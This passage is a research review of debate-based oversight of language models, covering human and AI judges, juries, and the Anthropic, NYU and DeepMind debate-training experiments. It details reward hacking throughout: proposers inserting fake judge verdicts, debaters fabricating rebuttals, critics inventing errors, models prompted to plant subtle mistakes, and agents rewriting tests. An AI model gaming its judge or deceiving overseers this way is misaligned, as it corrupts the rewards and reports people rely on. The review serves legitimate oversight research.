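Both games use known answers to train the verifier and the prover. When the answers are not known, developers would have to hope that a verifier trained to be hard to fool in mathematics would also be hard to fool in other subjects. Neither experiment tested this.

### Training a weak model on debates

A weak model can also learn to make better use of debates. In *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), two copies of Qwen-14B argued for opposite answers over three turns. The smaller Qwen-7B was then trained on questions with known answers, each paired with its debate. Four versions of Qwen-7B, each trained on different debates, labeled new questions, and another copy of Qwen-14B was trained on the average of their labels.

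On science questions, the larger model reached 92.6% accuracy when the smaller model had trained with debates, and 91.5% when it had trained without them. Training on the true answers gave 93.4%. On two other tasks, debates raised accuracy by 0.7 and 0.6 points. Consultancy, where one copy argued for a randomly chosen answer, gave almost no improvement over using no arguments.

On a fourth task, predicting which responses people prefer, even training on the true labels gave only 50.8% accuracy, which is about chance. It is therefore meaningless that the method recovered 70% of the performance gap on this task.

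The debaters weren't trained to debate, and the larger model learned by imitating labels. It had no chance to try many answers and repeat the ones that fooled the smaller model, so the experiment doesn't show that a judge trained this way would stay reliable under reinforcement learning.

### People and language models as judges

Using a language model as the judge assumes the model responds to arguments roughly as a person would. The October 2026 study by Carro and colleagues gives some reason to doubt this. Their participants began with a true or false belief about a general topic, such as whether supersonic passenger planes had ever existed. Each participant chose between two more specific statements, read a debate with three short turns per side, and chose again. Reading the debate raised their accuracy to 57.6%.

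Human judges were more accurate when they were confident. Among people who had read a debate, including those who went on to discuss it, accuracy was 61.3% overall and 74.0% for those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. Developers could therefore improve a reward based on human verdicts by ignoring the less confident ones. However, a cutoff of 85 would discard nearly three quarters of the verdicts and be only one percentage point more accurate than a cutoff of 75.

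For language models, the researchers wrote the true or false belief into the prompt. Debate tended to strengthen Claude Sonnet 4's initial belief. Its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% when it started with a true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% when it started with a false one. Other models did better, with overall accuracy rising from 53.8% to 60.9% for GPT-4o and from 50.3% to 60.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The small open models did worst. With no planted belief, Gemma-3-4B's accuracy fell from 72.3% to 47.5% after it read debates.

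The study's title says that weaker AI models don't correct their judgments through debate, which is too strong given the gains for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Planted beliefs are also a poor substitute for real ones. The prompt told models to answer from the assigned point of view but to revise it for good reasons, so a model that kept its view may just have been following instructions.

The language models that improved least were also often more accurate than people before the debate. Without planted beliefs, Claude Sonnet 4 was still right 79% of the time after debate had lowered its accuracy. If such verdicts set the reward, a debater arguing for the true statement would win 58 percentage points more often than one arguing for the false statement, compared with only 15 points under the human verdicts.

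But the models had probably learned many of these facts in training. Debate is supposed to help with questions that the judge can't already answer, and the evidence suggests that people judge those better. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, neither the human judges nor the AI judges had read the story being debated, and the humans were more accurate under every protocol, though those models are now old. Before using an AI judge in place of people, developers should test it on facts it can't have memorized and check that good arguments change its verdicts.

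### Juries

A group of judges is more accurate than a single judge only if its members make different mistakes. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and err independently, the majority is right 89.6% of the time, but only 80% if they all err on the same questions.

Voudouris, Witte and Akata applied this idea to debate in a 2026 theoretical paper. As Carro and colleagues summarize it, systematic errors by a judge could let dishonest debaters win, and a diverse jury might reduce that risk. But a majority vote preserves any error that most jurors share. A jury with good average accuracy can also fail, because trained debaters will look for the claims it judges least accurately.

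*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) distinguishes between juries that sample one model repeatedly and juries that combine different models. The eight votes in Kenton and colleagues' runs all come from one model, so they only reduce random noise. Combining different models may not help much either. In *SLMJury* (2026), which tested how well small models judge whether answers are correct, the best three-judge panel scored 89.61% and the best single judge 89.55%. Three judges of that quality would reach about 97% if their errors were independent, but the best models shared most of their mistakes. Letting the models discuss their verdicts made them slightly less accurate than the best member alone.

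Carro and colleagues found that juries worked better with human judges than with language models. When they grouped human verdicts into panels and weighted the votes by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. None of the voting methods significantly helped the language models, and panels of seven were no better than panels of three.

Discussion among judges could reduce accuracy, which fell from 49.0% to 44.0% when three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus. Even without that requirement, judges in the minority were about three times as likely to switch as those in the majority. Among minority judges, 25.8% of those who held the right answer gave it up, while 17.7% of those who held a wrong answer switched to the right one.

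Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% on panels of seven judges drawn from different models. These judges also had different personas, so it isn't clear which kind of diversity helped. The researchers didn't test voting on diverse panels, which would be a more natural way to set a training reward because it needs no discussion.

### How strong the judge should be

Researchers disagree about whether experiments should use weak judges. The main argument for weak judges is that debate is meant to let people supervise systems more capable than themselves, and an experiment with a strong judge doesn't test that. A strong judge may also leave the critic with nothing to add. Wang quotes Kenton and colleagues as saying that judge hacking worsens when the judge is weaker than the policy. If so, experiments with weak judges expose judge hacking, the problem that debate training most needs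 to solve.

The researchers on the concurrent MATH project now think that companies may prefer frontier models as judges. A company that trusts its newest model as much as its older ones has little reason to use an older one as the judge. It could tune the newest model on points that people can check until the model judges them at least as well as people do. It would then have to hope that this skill carries over to harder questions. The researchers still see value in experiments with weak judges, but suspect that studies of people judging with AI assistance would reveal more about human oversight.

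There is good evidence that stronger judges help. Wang took the wrong answers that a judge would have rejected before training and measured the share it accepted late in training. For the smaller policy, this share was about 98% with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge, 82% with a 3-billion one and 37% with a 7-billion one. Size isn't the only factor, since the share was 85% with a 7-billion-parameter judge from the OLMo family. The audit in *Right Answer, Wrong Method* also found that judges miss shortcuts on problems they can't solve themselves. Such misses are dangerous in training because they reward the policy for bad work.

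But a policy can fool a judge stronger than itself. Most of Wang's judges were larger than the policies that fooled them, and an 8-billion-parameter model fooled GPT-4.1 in the Meta experiments. Using the same model as judge and debater may also cause problems. When Kirchner and colleagues made the verifier as large as the prover, the verifier stopped becoming more robust from round to round, perhaps because the prover could predict its mistakes more easily, though they couldn't rule out poorly chosen training settings.

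For an actual training run, the strongest model that developers trust still seems the best choice of judge. Experiments with weak judges remain useful because even the strongest trusted judge is an existing model, and training is meant to produce a better one.

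## Preference training with assigned answers

The first experiments that trained language models to debate as a form of oversight gave each debater an answer to defend. Researchers could therefore measure whether better debaters made the judge more accurate, but not whether the model's own answers improved. Both experiments below used questions from QuALITY about stories that the debaters could read but the judge couldn't.

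### Anthropic's 2023 experiment

In *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, Radhakrishnan (2023) describes training debaters and a judge that all started as fine-tuned versions of Claude 2. Each debater wrote one speech without seeing the other's. In earlier attempts at Anthropic, the models had failed to engage with their opponents and had not been coherent enough to debate for several rounds.

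The debaters trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm for online reinforcement learning. Each debater's reward was the judge's logit for its assigned answer minus the logit for the other answer. Logits are the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities, and the difference between these two is the logarithm of the odds. If the judge gave one answer a 90% chance and the other 10%, the debater assigned the first answer received ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, and its opponent received about −2.2. At 50% each, both received zero.

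In initial runs with a fixed judge, the debater learned a stylistic trick. When it had to defend the wrong answer, it always began by admitting that the right one might look correct at first glance. Radhakrishnan then trained the judge alongside the debaters, using the correct answers to the training questions, and the trick stopped being a problem.

Later versions of the debater beat earlier ones. The judge's accuracy on 500 held-out questions also rose, from 73.1% to 77.7% after 50 steps. A second judge, which trained on the same questions but never saw any arguments, stayed at about 67%, so the first judge had learned to make better use of the arguments. These figures average over debaters of every strength, so they show the effect of training the judge, which required an answer key. Radhakrishnan found that the debaters' strength had no clear effect on the judge's accuracy.

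Radhakrishnan attributes the flat result to the models not being capable enough yet. Self-play also makes such a result likely, because the same model argues both sides. Training improves its arguments for wrong answers as well as right ones, and the judge becomes more accurate only if the arguments for right answers improve more. Right answers apparently had only a modest advantage, since the judge's accuracy dropped considerably when the stronger debater argued for the wrong answer.

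### A tuned judge and imitation-trained debaters

Arnesen, Rein and Michael at New York University reported the first gain in judge accuracy from training debaters, in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). Their debates had two turns. In each turn, both debaters wrote a speech at the same time, and they read each other's first speech before writing the second. The judge read all four speeches and gave a probability for each answer.

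The debaters were copies of Llama-3-8B, a small open model, in a version with a context window long enough for a whole story. Open models need some preparation before they can debate. According to *NYU Debate Training Update* (Arnesen, 2024), an interim report on the project, Llama 2 and Mixtral sounded like high school debaters. They greeted the judge, spoke in generalities and often ran out of space before reaching their main argument. The researchers therefore first trained Llama-3-8B to imitate 2,574 debate speeches, 564 from debates between people and the rest from GPT-4-Turbo.

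The judge, GPT-4-Turbo, gave overconfident probabilities and agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time, although the consultant defended the wrong answer in half the cases. It was also easy to trick. In the interim experiments, its error rate rose by ten percentage points when a speech for the wrong answer began and ended by restating the question and that answer. Ending the speech with a line that imitated the judge's own verdict had the same effect.

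To fix this, the researchers tuned the judge on 851 debates and 760 consultancies, using the verdicts and confidence levels of human judges. About 10% of those verdicts were wrong. But in the interim experiments, tuning on human verdicts produced better-calibrated probabilities than tuning on correct answers, probably because correct answers don't indicate uncertainty. Tuning raised the judge's accuracy from 69% to 74%. It also cut the Brier score, the average squared error of the probabilities, from 0.29 to 0.17. A judge that always gave 50% would score 0.25. The two tricks no longer worked on the tuned judge.

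The judge stayed frozen while the debaters trained. It was a much more capable model than the debaters, and its only disadvantage was that it couldn't read the story. Arnesen explains in an interim report that weaker judges made too many errors, and acknowledges that the project had no evidence yet that a weaker model could supervise a stronger one through debate.

### Learning from pairs of speeches

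After the imitation stage, the researchers used a modified form of direct preference optimization (DPO), which they found easier to implement and tune than PPO. DPO learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt. Here, each pair is two speeches that defend the same answer at the same point in a debate.

DPO compares the model in training, π, with a frozen copy from before this stage, πref. For a better speech y₀ and a worse speech y₁, it calculates how far training has shifted the model toward the better one:

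m = log[π(y₀) / πref(y₀)] − log[π(y₁) / πref(y₁)]

The loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, is:

DPO loss = −log σ(βm)

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Here σ(βm) is the model's probability that y₀ is the better speech. Before training, m is 0 and this probability is 50%. The constant β controls how strongly training holds the model to its original behavior. With a higher β, a smaller shift from that behavior produces the same probability.

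Ordinary DPO uses only the information that one speech is better. If the judge's confidence in the debater's answer is 70% after one speech and 50% after another, DPO treats the pair exactly as it would if the figures were 51% and 49%. Arnesen and colleagues use the size of the difference to set a target. If C₀ and C₁ are the judge's confidence levels after the two speeches, the new loss is:

P = σ(γ(C₀ − C₁))

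Q = σ(βm)

Loss = −P log Q − (1 − P) log(1 − Q) − απ(y₀)

P is the target probability that y₀ is the better speech, and Q is the model's current probability. The constant γ controls how quickly the target approaches 100% as the gap in confidence widens. For debate, the researchers set γ to 7, β to 0.5 and α to 0.005.

The last term is meant to make the better speech more likely in absolute terms, because m can also rise when both speeches become less likely but the worse one's probability falls further. The paper prints a plus sign before this term, which would have the opposite effect and must be a mistake. The probability of any complete speech is so tiny that the term would have almost no effect as written. The training code probably uses the logarithm of the probability, as supervised training normally does.

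### One branching debate

The researchers generate the pairs with branching rollouts. They choose one debater as the target and have it write two speeches instead of one on each turn. The two opening speeches create two versions of the debate, and the two replies in each version turn these into four complete transcripts. The score for a reply is the judge's confidence at the end of its transcript. An opening speech gets the average score of the two transcripts that contain it.

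Suppose the judge's final confidence in the target debater's answer is 78% and 62% in the transcripts that follow the first opening speech, and 51% and 49% in those that follow the second. The opening speeches then score 70% and 50%, and the debate produces three pairs:

| Pair | Judge's confidence | Ordinary DPO target | Soft target P | Change in relative probability at the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
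| Opening speeches | 70% and 50% | 100% | 80% | 16 times |
| Replies after the first opening | 78% and 62% | 100% | 75% | 9 times |
| Replies after the second opening | 51% and 49% | 100% | 53% | 1.3 times |

For the opening speeches, P = σ(7 × 0.2) = σ(1.4) ≈ 0.802. The model starts with m = 0 and Q = 0.5, so the main part of the loss is about 0.693. The slope of the loss with respect to m is β(Q − P) = 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.802) ≈ −0.15. The slope is negative, so the update increases m and makes the first opening more likely relative to the second.

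The model reaches the target when βm = 1.4, so m = 2.8. The first opening is then about 16 (e^2.8) times more likely relative to the second than it was at the start. The loss there is 0.497 and the slope is zero. If m rises further, the slope turns positive and the next update lowers m, apart from the small effect of the last term. Ordinary DPO has no such stopping point and would keep widening the gap in likelihood between the speeches, even for the two replies that the judge rated 51% and 49%.

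The researchers also tried setting the target from the logarithm of the judge's confidence, or from the log-odds that Radhakrishnan had used as a reward. After one round of training, the logarithm version beat a model trained with ordinary DPO in 67% of debates, and the log-odds version beat it in 71%. Both narrowly lost to the version that used the confidence directly. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from using the size of the difference at all, rather than from the exact formula.

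The speeches in each pair respond to the same debate so far, as in the prefix-then-diverge scheme that Kenton and colleagues later used. The scores are still noisy because each opening speech's score depends on only two replies.

Training had two rounds. In each, the current model generated 7,512 pairs from 1,252 questions, arguing both sides of every question. The second round restarted from the imitation-trained model and used the pairs from both rounds. The model that wrote the debates changed only once, whereas in online reinforcement learning it would have changed at every step. The results therefore provide little evidence of how reliable the judge would have remained against a policy that kept adapting to it.

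### Judge accuracy rose with debate but not consultancy

The researchers used 433 new questions to test versions of the debater from different points in training. They estimated how often each version would beat an average opponent from the same group. This win rate rose from 31% for the imitation-trained model to 67% for the fully trained one. In direct matches, the fully trained model beat the imitation-trained one 82.5% of the time.

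The judge was four percentage points more accurate when both debaters were copies of the final model than when both were copies of the imitation-trained one. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 10⁻⁶). Training the debaters required no answer key. The same trend appeared both on questions the imitation-trained model would have answered correctly itself and on those it would have answered incorrectly.

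For comparison, the researchers trained a consultant to persuade the judge with no opponent. The judge sided with the consultant 36% of the time at first and about half the time by the end, but became no more accurate.

Consultancy takes three forms. In single consultancy, the judge reads the case for one answer. In ensembled consultancy, it reads the case for each answer separately, and a script averages the resulting probabilities. In double consultancy, it reads both cases together. The next table gives the judge's accuracy, averaged over versions of the debater or consultant from throughout training. Questions count as easier if the imitation-trained debater chose the right answer when it could pick a side. It chose correctly 66% of the time.

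| | All questions | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 77% | 82.5% | 65.7% |
| Double consultancy | 75% | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Ensembled consultancy | 72% | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| Single consultancy | 68% | 73.5% | 56.7% |

Averaging can help by canceling out a judge's tendency to believe whoever is speaking. For example, a judge might give the right answer an 80% chance after reading the argument for it, but only a 40% chance after reading the argument for the wrong answer. In single consultancy, the judge gets the question wrong when it reads only the second argument. Ensembled consultancy averages the two chances to get (80% + 40%)/2 = 60%, so the judge gets the question right.

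Debate beats single consultancy by nine points, but seven of those don't require the debaters to interact. Four come from averaging the verdicts on both sides, and three from letting the judge compare the two cases directly. The other two come from training the models against an opponent and letting them read each other's speeches. Those two points are concentrated on the harder questions, where debate leads double consultancy by 3.7 points, compared with 0.3 on the easier ones. This is mildly encouraging, because judges most need help with harder questions.

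### Why the judge became more accurate

To check how much refutation mattered, Arnesen and colleagues trained separate models for one-turn debates, in which debaters can't reply to each other. The judge was just as accurate as in two-turn debates, so the replies don't seem to have helped.

The published transcripts suggest why. In one, the question is whether a man planned to ask his girlfriend to live with him for a while or to marry him forever. One fully trained debater claims in its opening speech that its opponent's quotation isn't in the story, before it has seen anything the opponent wrote. In its second speech, it repeats the opponent's quotation word for word and says that this is a different one. The debater has learned to produce text that looks like a rebuttal but gives the judge no useful information.

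Training against an opponent still seems to have had some effect. In both one-turn debate and one-turn double consultancy, the judge sees two speeches written independently. From halfway through training, the judge was more accurate with every version of the debater than with any version of the consultant. These differences were statistically significant except in the comparison with the final consultant, so the debaters must have learned to write speeches that were more useful to the judge. However, the interim report found no significant difference in one-turn debates with other models (p = 0.38), so the effect is probably small or depends on the model.

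The debaters may have become more useful by quoting more. Fully trained debaters quoted 96% more words from the story than the imitation-trained model did. Consultants quoted 70% less, although this trend was barely significant, and 98% of what the final consultant quoted in its second speech had already appeared in its first. A debater has more reason to quote than a consultant, which has no opponent, because an unsupported claim looks weak next to an opposing claim backed by a verified quotation.

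On this explanation, the judge became more accurate largely because it read more of the hidden story. This also fits Radhakrishnan's results from the Anthropic experiment, where the amount of quoted material stayed roughly constant during training and stronger debaters didn't clearly make the judge more accurate. But the two experiments differ in many other ways, and neither tested the explanation directly. Researchers could test it by limiting every version of the debater to the same number of quoted words. If accuracy then stopped rising with training, the extra quotations would be the likely cause of the earlier gains.

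Quoting more doesn't always provide more evidence. In the transcript about the girlfriend, the other debater twice quotes a long passage about the man kicking a broken elevator door, which gives no evidence of what he planned to ask. The benefit might also disappear on tasks such as mathematics, where there is no hidden text to reveal.

The researchers also checked whether the models had only learned the quirks of one judge. They compared each model's win rate under the tuned judge with its win rate under an untuned GPT-4o judge. The correlation was 0.98 for debaters and 0.51 for consultants. The researchers take this as a sign that debaters learned generally convincing arguments, while consultants learned to exploit their particular judge.

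That is plausible, but the comparison is biased toward debate. The debaters' win rates ranged from 31% to 67%, while the consultants' range was less than half as wide. The same amount of noise lowers a correlation more when the underlying differences are small. GPT-4o also comes from the same company as the tuned judge, so a trick that fools one may well fool the other.

### What assigned answers leave out

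Because the researchers assigned the answers, exactly half were correct before and after training. In the earlier formula for the proposer's reward, p stayed at 0.5, so the model could raise its reward only by arguing better.

The results suggest that a model free to choose its side would have an incentive to pick the right answer. When two copies of the debater argued, the one with the right answer won 77% of the time. If the model could choose and its opponent always took the other side, picking the right answer would raise its chance of winning from 23% to 77%, a gain of 54 percentage points. The gain would be about 31 points on the harder questions. But this assumes that the judge stays equally accurate as the model adapts, which the experiment didn't test.

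It is unclear whether learning to win also made the debater better at recognizing the right answer. A simple first test would have been to let it pick a side after DPO, but the researchers don't give a figure for this. They did let the imitation-trained model pick sides, to sort the questions by difficulty, and it picked the right answer 66% of the time. Arnesen's interim report had called whether training improves the model's own judgment a separate question, mainly of interest to researchers who want debate to make the model itself more truthful. The project focused instead on whether a judge can get accurate answers out of debates, which also matters to developers who don't trust their model.

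Michael, one of the three researchers, made a similar point in his October 2024 talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*. He said that experiments had shown debate could make the supervisor more accurate, but that the goal was to make the trained model more accurate. He expected this to require about as much investment as companies already put into training on human feedback, because models were still poor at both debating and judging.

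Michael also pointed to a problem that doesn't show up when answers are assigned. In these QuALITY debates, one of the two answers is always right. When models write their own answers, both may be wrong, and a judge that must pick a winner will reward whichever wrong answer sounds better.

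## Reinforcement learning on mathematics with a weaker judge

In Google DeepMind's August 2026 experiment, the proposer wrote its own answers, so Kenton and colleagues could measure whether debate training makes the model itself more accurate. They used a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model as the policy and the weaker Flash Lite as the frozen judge. They trained on half of the AIME-like problems and held out the other half for evaluation.

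The experiment had four main conditions: plain RLAIF as the baseline, debate with a critique, debate with a critique and a rebuttal, and RLVR.

### How the baseline failed

The baseline model's accuracy on held-out problems rose to a peak of 72.6% and then fell, while its reward kept rising. The correlation between the judge's verdicts and the correctness of the answers, measured by the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), declined steadily.

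The proposer's most common trick was to add comments to its solution in the voice of the judge or an opponent. At 30% of the way through training, about 90% of solutions contained such comments, and almost all did by 60% of the way through. The proposer also claimed great confidence, skipped steps and declared problems flawed.

One published transcript concerns a problem about a secretary's pile of letters. During the day, the boss puts letters 1 to 9 on top of the pile in that order, and the secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. By lunch, the secretary has typed letter 8. The task is to count the possible typing orders after lunch.

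The proposer reasoned that each of letters 1 to 7 is either still in the pile or not, which gives 2⁷ = 128 possibilities, and that letter 9 always comes next. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch too, or letter 9 may arrive after the secretary has typed some of the others. If k of the first seven letters remain, letter 9 can take any of k + 1 places in the order or be missing from it, so there are k + 2 possible orders. Adding these over all 128 possibilities gives 704.

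After its solution, the proposer wrote a long commentary claiming that "Bob can't find flaws" and describing an imaginary judge who praises the logic. The real judge then went through the argument and accepted it. It wrote that the secretary would type letter 9 last, although the solution had put that letter first, and didn't mention the contradiction.

The proposer may have picked up this trick from its prompt, which warned that an opponent called Bob would scrutinize the solution and that it had to be "exceptionally legible" to a judge who might be less capable. The baseline had no such opponent, but the fake commentary repeatedly mentions Bob and borrows the prompt's words. With a plainer prompt, the proposer might have learned different tricks or taken longer to learn them, but it would probably still have learned some, since Wang's small models also fooled their judges.

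The judge's visible responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 during training, and its checks became more superficial. The judge's weights never changed, so something about the solutions must have caused this. Perhaps the judge writes less of its own assessment when a solution already includes a favorable one.

A developer who noticed the fake comments could penalize them or delete them before the judge reads the solution. The experiment included no such baseline, so it is unclear how much of debate's advantage a simple filter would have removed. But such fixes can make gaming worse. In *Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer*, Nagori (2026) trained models to answer questions from retrieved documents, using simple measures of word overlap as rewards in place of the criteria automated judges use. The models learned to copy the documents, and a formatting penalty, a common remedy for gaming, increased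 the copying. The copying rate was 0.99 with the penalty and 0.27 in runs that used only a cleaning step. On a set of biomedical questions, average accuracy fell from 0.51 before training to 0.21 after training with Nagori's own code, although an automated judge would have rated the copied text as highly faithful to its source.

### The results with a critic

With a critic, the reward rose less and the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer. Accuracy reached a slightly higher peak and then stayed close to it.

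| | Runs | What sets the reward | Peak accuracy | Accuracy after the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3 | Judge reads the solution | 72.63% | Falls |
| Debate with a critique | 4 | Judge reads the solution and critique | 74.74% | Stays roughly level |
| RLVR | 1 | Answer key | 77.30% | Stays roughly level |

Late in training, the proposer no longer impersonated the judge, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed. In one debate, 65% of the way through a run, it had to find the smallest value of an expression in three positive numbers. It assumed that a certain sum could be as low as about 3.62 and calculated its answer from that. The critic pointed out that no suitable positive numbers produce this sum. The judge checked the claim, agreed and rejected the answer, much as Irving and colleagues had hoped a judge would.

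By these figures, debate recovered 45% of the gap between the baseline and RLVR, but that share is very uncertain. It would be 66% if the true RLVR result were 75.85%, the lower end of its 95% interval, and 34% if the true result were as far above the estimate as 75.85% is below it.

The evidence that debate had the higher peak is also weaker than it looks. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that it did, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident. Their calculation treats every attempt as independent, although attempts at the same problem tend to succeed or fail together. If the data were equivalent to only a quarter as many independent attempts, the probability would be about 93%.

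The way they chose the peaks may also have favored debate. For each run, they took the point in training where held-out accuracy measured highest, which partly selects for luck. A debate run stays near its best for a long time, so it has more chances of a lucky measurement than a baseline run that soon declines. This could explain some of the two-point difference.

Three of the four debate runs had different word limits for the critic, and the fourth had a different prompt. All four gave similar results, so the benefit doesn't seem to depend on the exact setting within that range.

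### Knowing when to stop

Debate's stable accuracy later in training is more valuable than its two-point gain, which alone would hardly justify the extra cost and complexity. A developer without an answer key sees only the reward, which keeps rising while the baseline model gets worse, and would probably train past the baseline's peak. In practice, debate's advantage is therefore the difference between its plateau and the baseline's accuracy when training stops, which could be much more than two points.

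Developers have other warning signs. Anyone who read a few baseline solutions would have noticed the fake judge, and could have stopped training or gone back to an earlier version of the model. The judge's shrinking responses were also a clue, but an unreliable one, because weakening the judge shortened its responses in every protocol, including those that kept accuracy higher. And a reader who can't solve the problems could easily miss a subtler trick than impersonation.

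In their post on the experiment, Kenton and colleagues give another reason to prevent reward hacking. A coding agent rewarded for rewriting the tests it is supposed to pass might learn more generally that the ends justify the means. For them, the main reason to train with debate is to stop such lessons from carrying over to other tasks, more than to train on tasks designed specifically to teach honesty. The experiment doesn't test this, because it measured accuracy and the judge's verdicts but not the models' behavior on other tasks. A useful follow-up would test whether the baseline model became more deceptive on unrelated tasks and the debate-trained model did not.

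Accuracy under debate might also have fallen with more training, since the judge's MCC still declined slowly in the main debate runs. The lower learning rate in those runs may account for part of their stability.

### Why accuracy leveled off below RLVR

Debate's accuracy leveled off 2.6 points below the RLVR peak, and Kenton and colleagues don't know why. Interference between the two roles may partly explain this. In a separate test, the critic was also slow to learn to convince the judge of the truth, even when its reward was based on an answer key.

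At its peak, the debate-trained model still got about 25% of held-out problems wrong, and replacing the judge with a perfect reward would apparently have fixed only about a tenth of those. The model started slightly below the judge's score of 66.7%, so the baseline gained at least 6 points before the model learned to fool the judge and its accuracy declined. Debate gained at least 8 points and RLVR more than 10.

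The small gap between the baseline and RLVR makes protocols hard to compare in this setting. Two versions of debate that differ by half a point would be hard to tell apart. RLVR also may not be a true ceiling. Its reward on the training problems began to fall around 40% of the way through the run, after held-out accuracy had leveled off, so a better-tuned run might have scored higher.

### The weakened judge

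The baseline proposer fooled the weakened judge faster than the ordinary one, because the weakened judge couldn't reason before giving its verdict. It again used impersonation, writing lines such as "The judge is convinced." Adding a critique helped, and adding a rebuttal as well brought accuracy close to the level reached under the ordinary judge with only a critique.

In those two conditions, the judge's MCC fell at about the same rate, although the weakened judge started lower. Kenton and colleagues suggest that maintaining accuracy may depend more on how quickly a judge gets worse than on how good it is at the start. This fits the theory of Rad and colleagues, in which a judge only has to stay better than chance. If this holds more widely, developers should compare protocols over long training runs, because the speed of a judge's decline is hard to predict from a test before training.

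In a transcript from 35% of the way through training, the proposer solved an equation correctly. The critic named no error but asked the judge to look closely at how the solution used a derivative. In its rebuttal, the proposer said its derivative was "standard and correct" and restated its argument. The judge sided with the proposer in four sentences.

The rebuttal may not have changed this verdict, since the judge might have ignored such a vague critique anyway. A proposer with a wrong derivative could also have claimed it was standard and correct. The comparison between whole training runs is better evidence for rebuttals. But the researchers report the number of runs only for the main comparison, so the ranking of the protocols under the weakened judge may depend on a single run of each.

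### Players told to mislead the judge

In another test, the proposer was prompted to deceive the judge by solving the problem privately, planning one subtle mistake such as a wrong sign, and presenting a convincing solution that ended in a wrong answer. In some runs with the weakened judge, the critic was also prompted to argue for the wrong verdict. The judge's instructions and the rewards stayed the same.

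At first the proposer followed the prompt, often clumsily. One solution included the line "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer." In another, 5% of the way through training, the proposer had to find the smallest whole number whose square root, cube root and so on up to the eighth root all round down to different values. It tried five cases, found that none worked, and answered 1024 anyway. The judge nearly accepted this, claiming at one point that 1024 was the known answer, but then realized that it had miscalculated the eighth root. The seventh and eighth roots of 1024 both round down to 2, so the answer was wrong.

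Training overrode the prompt in each protocol. Accuracy rose to about the same peak as with the ordinary instructions, and by late in training the proposer was trying to solve the problems. Kenton and colleagues think this happened because solving them was an easier way to win than deceiving the judge. That makes sense as long as the judge accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones, because giving a wrong answer, as prompted, then reduces the proposer's reward.

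This also happened in the baseline, so it was due to the reward rather than to debate specifically. Debate again produced a more reliable judge and a higher peak. With the weakened judge, the misleading prompt even delayed the baseline's reward hacking. The proposer spent about the first 20% of training learning to ignore its instructions, and by then its reward was already high, so it had less to gain from reward hacking.

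Training didn't correct the critic in the same way. It was prompted to defend wrong answers and invent flaws in correct ones. A critic earns reward when the judge rejects an answer, so defending wrong answers lowers its reward, but inventing flaws can raise it. Late in training, the critic still claimed arithmetic errors that didn't exist, and the weakened judge often accepted these claims. This made the judge's verdicts worse, but the proposer still became about as accurate as it did against an ordinary critic.

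The researchers call this a relatively mild test. A prompt doesn't change the model's weights, which still hold its tendency to solve problems correctly, so training only has to teach the model to ignore the prompt. A model that had acquired a harmful goal through earlier training would be a harder case. It might give correct answers throughout debate training because they earn reward, but still pursue its goal when nobody is checking.

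### Tricks that work on every problem

In the RLVR run, the reward was much higher on the training problems than on the held-out ones. The gap was far smaller when a judge set the reward, with or without a critic. For the baseline model, the small gap is less encouraging than usual, because part of what carried over to new problems was its ability to fool the judge.

Kenton and colleagues tested this by training on only a fifth of the problems. With the answer key, the reward on training problems rose faster than before, but held-out accuracy was lower, a typical sign of overfitting. With the judge and no critic, held-out accuracy was also lower, but the gap in reward widened much less.

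Their tentative explanation is that mathematical skills are specific to certain kinds of question, while a judge's weaknesses are similar everywhere. Knowing how to count the secretary's letters helps with only a few other problems, but a model can add a fake verdict from the judge to the end of any solution. They say they don't yet understand the gap and plan to study it further.

If the explanation is right, testing a model on new problems, the usual protection against overfitting, doesn't protect against reward hacking, because the reward will rise on those problems too. To detect the hacking, developers need a measure of quality that doesn't come from the same judge. Mixed training sets are also a risk, because a few problems on which the judge is easy to fool could teach the model tricks that it then uses on all the others.

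### Two remedies that failed

The researchers tried two ways to make the judge harder to fool without a critic. When the judge compared two solutions instead of assessing one, the policy learned to exploit it even faster. This test was preliminary and had no held-out problems, so it shows little about how well the policy's tricks carried over to new questions.

The other idea was to make solutions easier to check by having the proposer write them as numbered steps, each with a character limit. The proposer lost reward if it broke the format. Accuracy improved more slowly than in the baseline, peaked lower and then fell faster. Kenton and colleagues speculate that the format took capacity away from the mathematics. That isn't entirely convincing, because the proposer could still reason at length in private before writing the steps. Alternatively, the short steps may have left out justifications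 that would have revealed a mistake. The researchers didn't examine these transcripts in detail.

### Repeating the experiment

No independent replication appears to have been published by December 2026. The judge is publicly available, but the problems and the training algorithm are private, so outside researchers would have to substitute their own. That would be a better test than an exact replication of whether the result generalizes.

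New problems would be especially useful. The question about the secretary's letters comes from the 1988 AIME, so the policy and the judge may both have seen it and its solution before the experiment. A judge that remembers answers has an advantage it wouldn't have on open research questions, although in this case the judge accepted the wrong answer.

Using a judge from another company could also help, since a proposer may be better at predicting the mistakes of a related model. But related models may also agree more often on what counts as a good argument, which would make honest critiques more effective. It is hard to say which effect would be larger.

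In the concurrent project on MATH, the closest thing to a second test, debate training also made the proposer more accurate. But the judge's verdicts there got worse during training, because the critic learned to win with false objections.

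## How critics learn to exploit the judge

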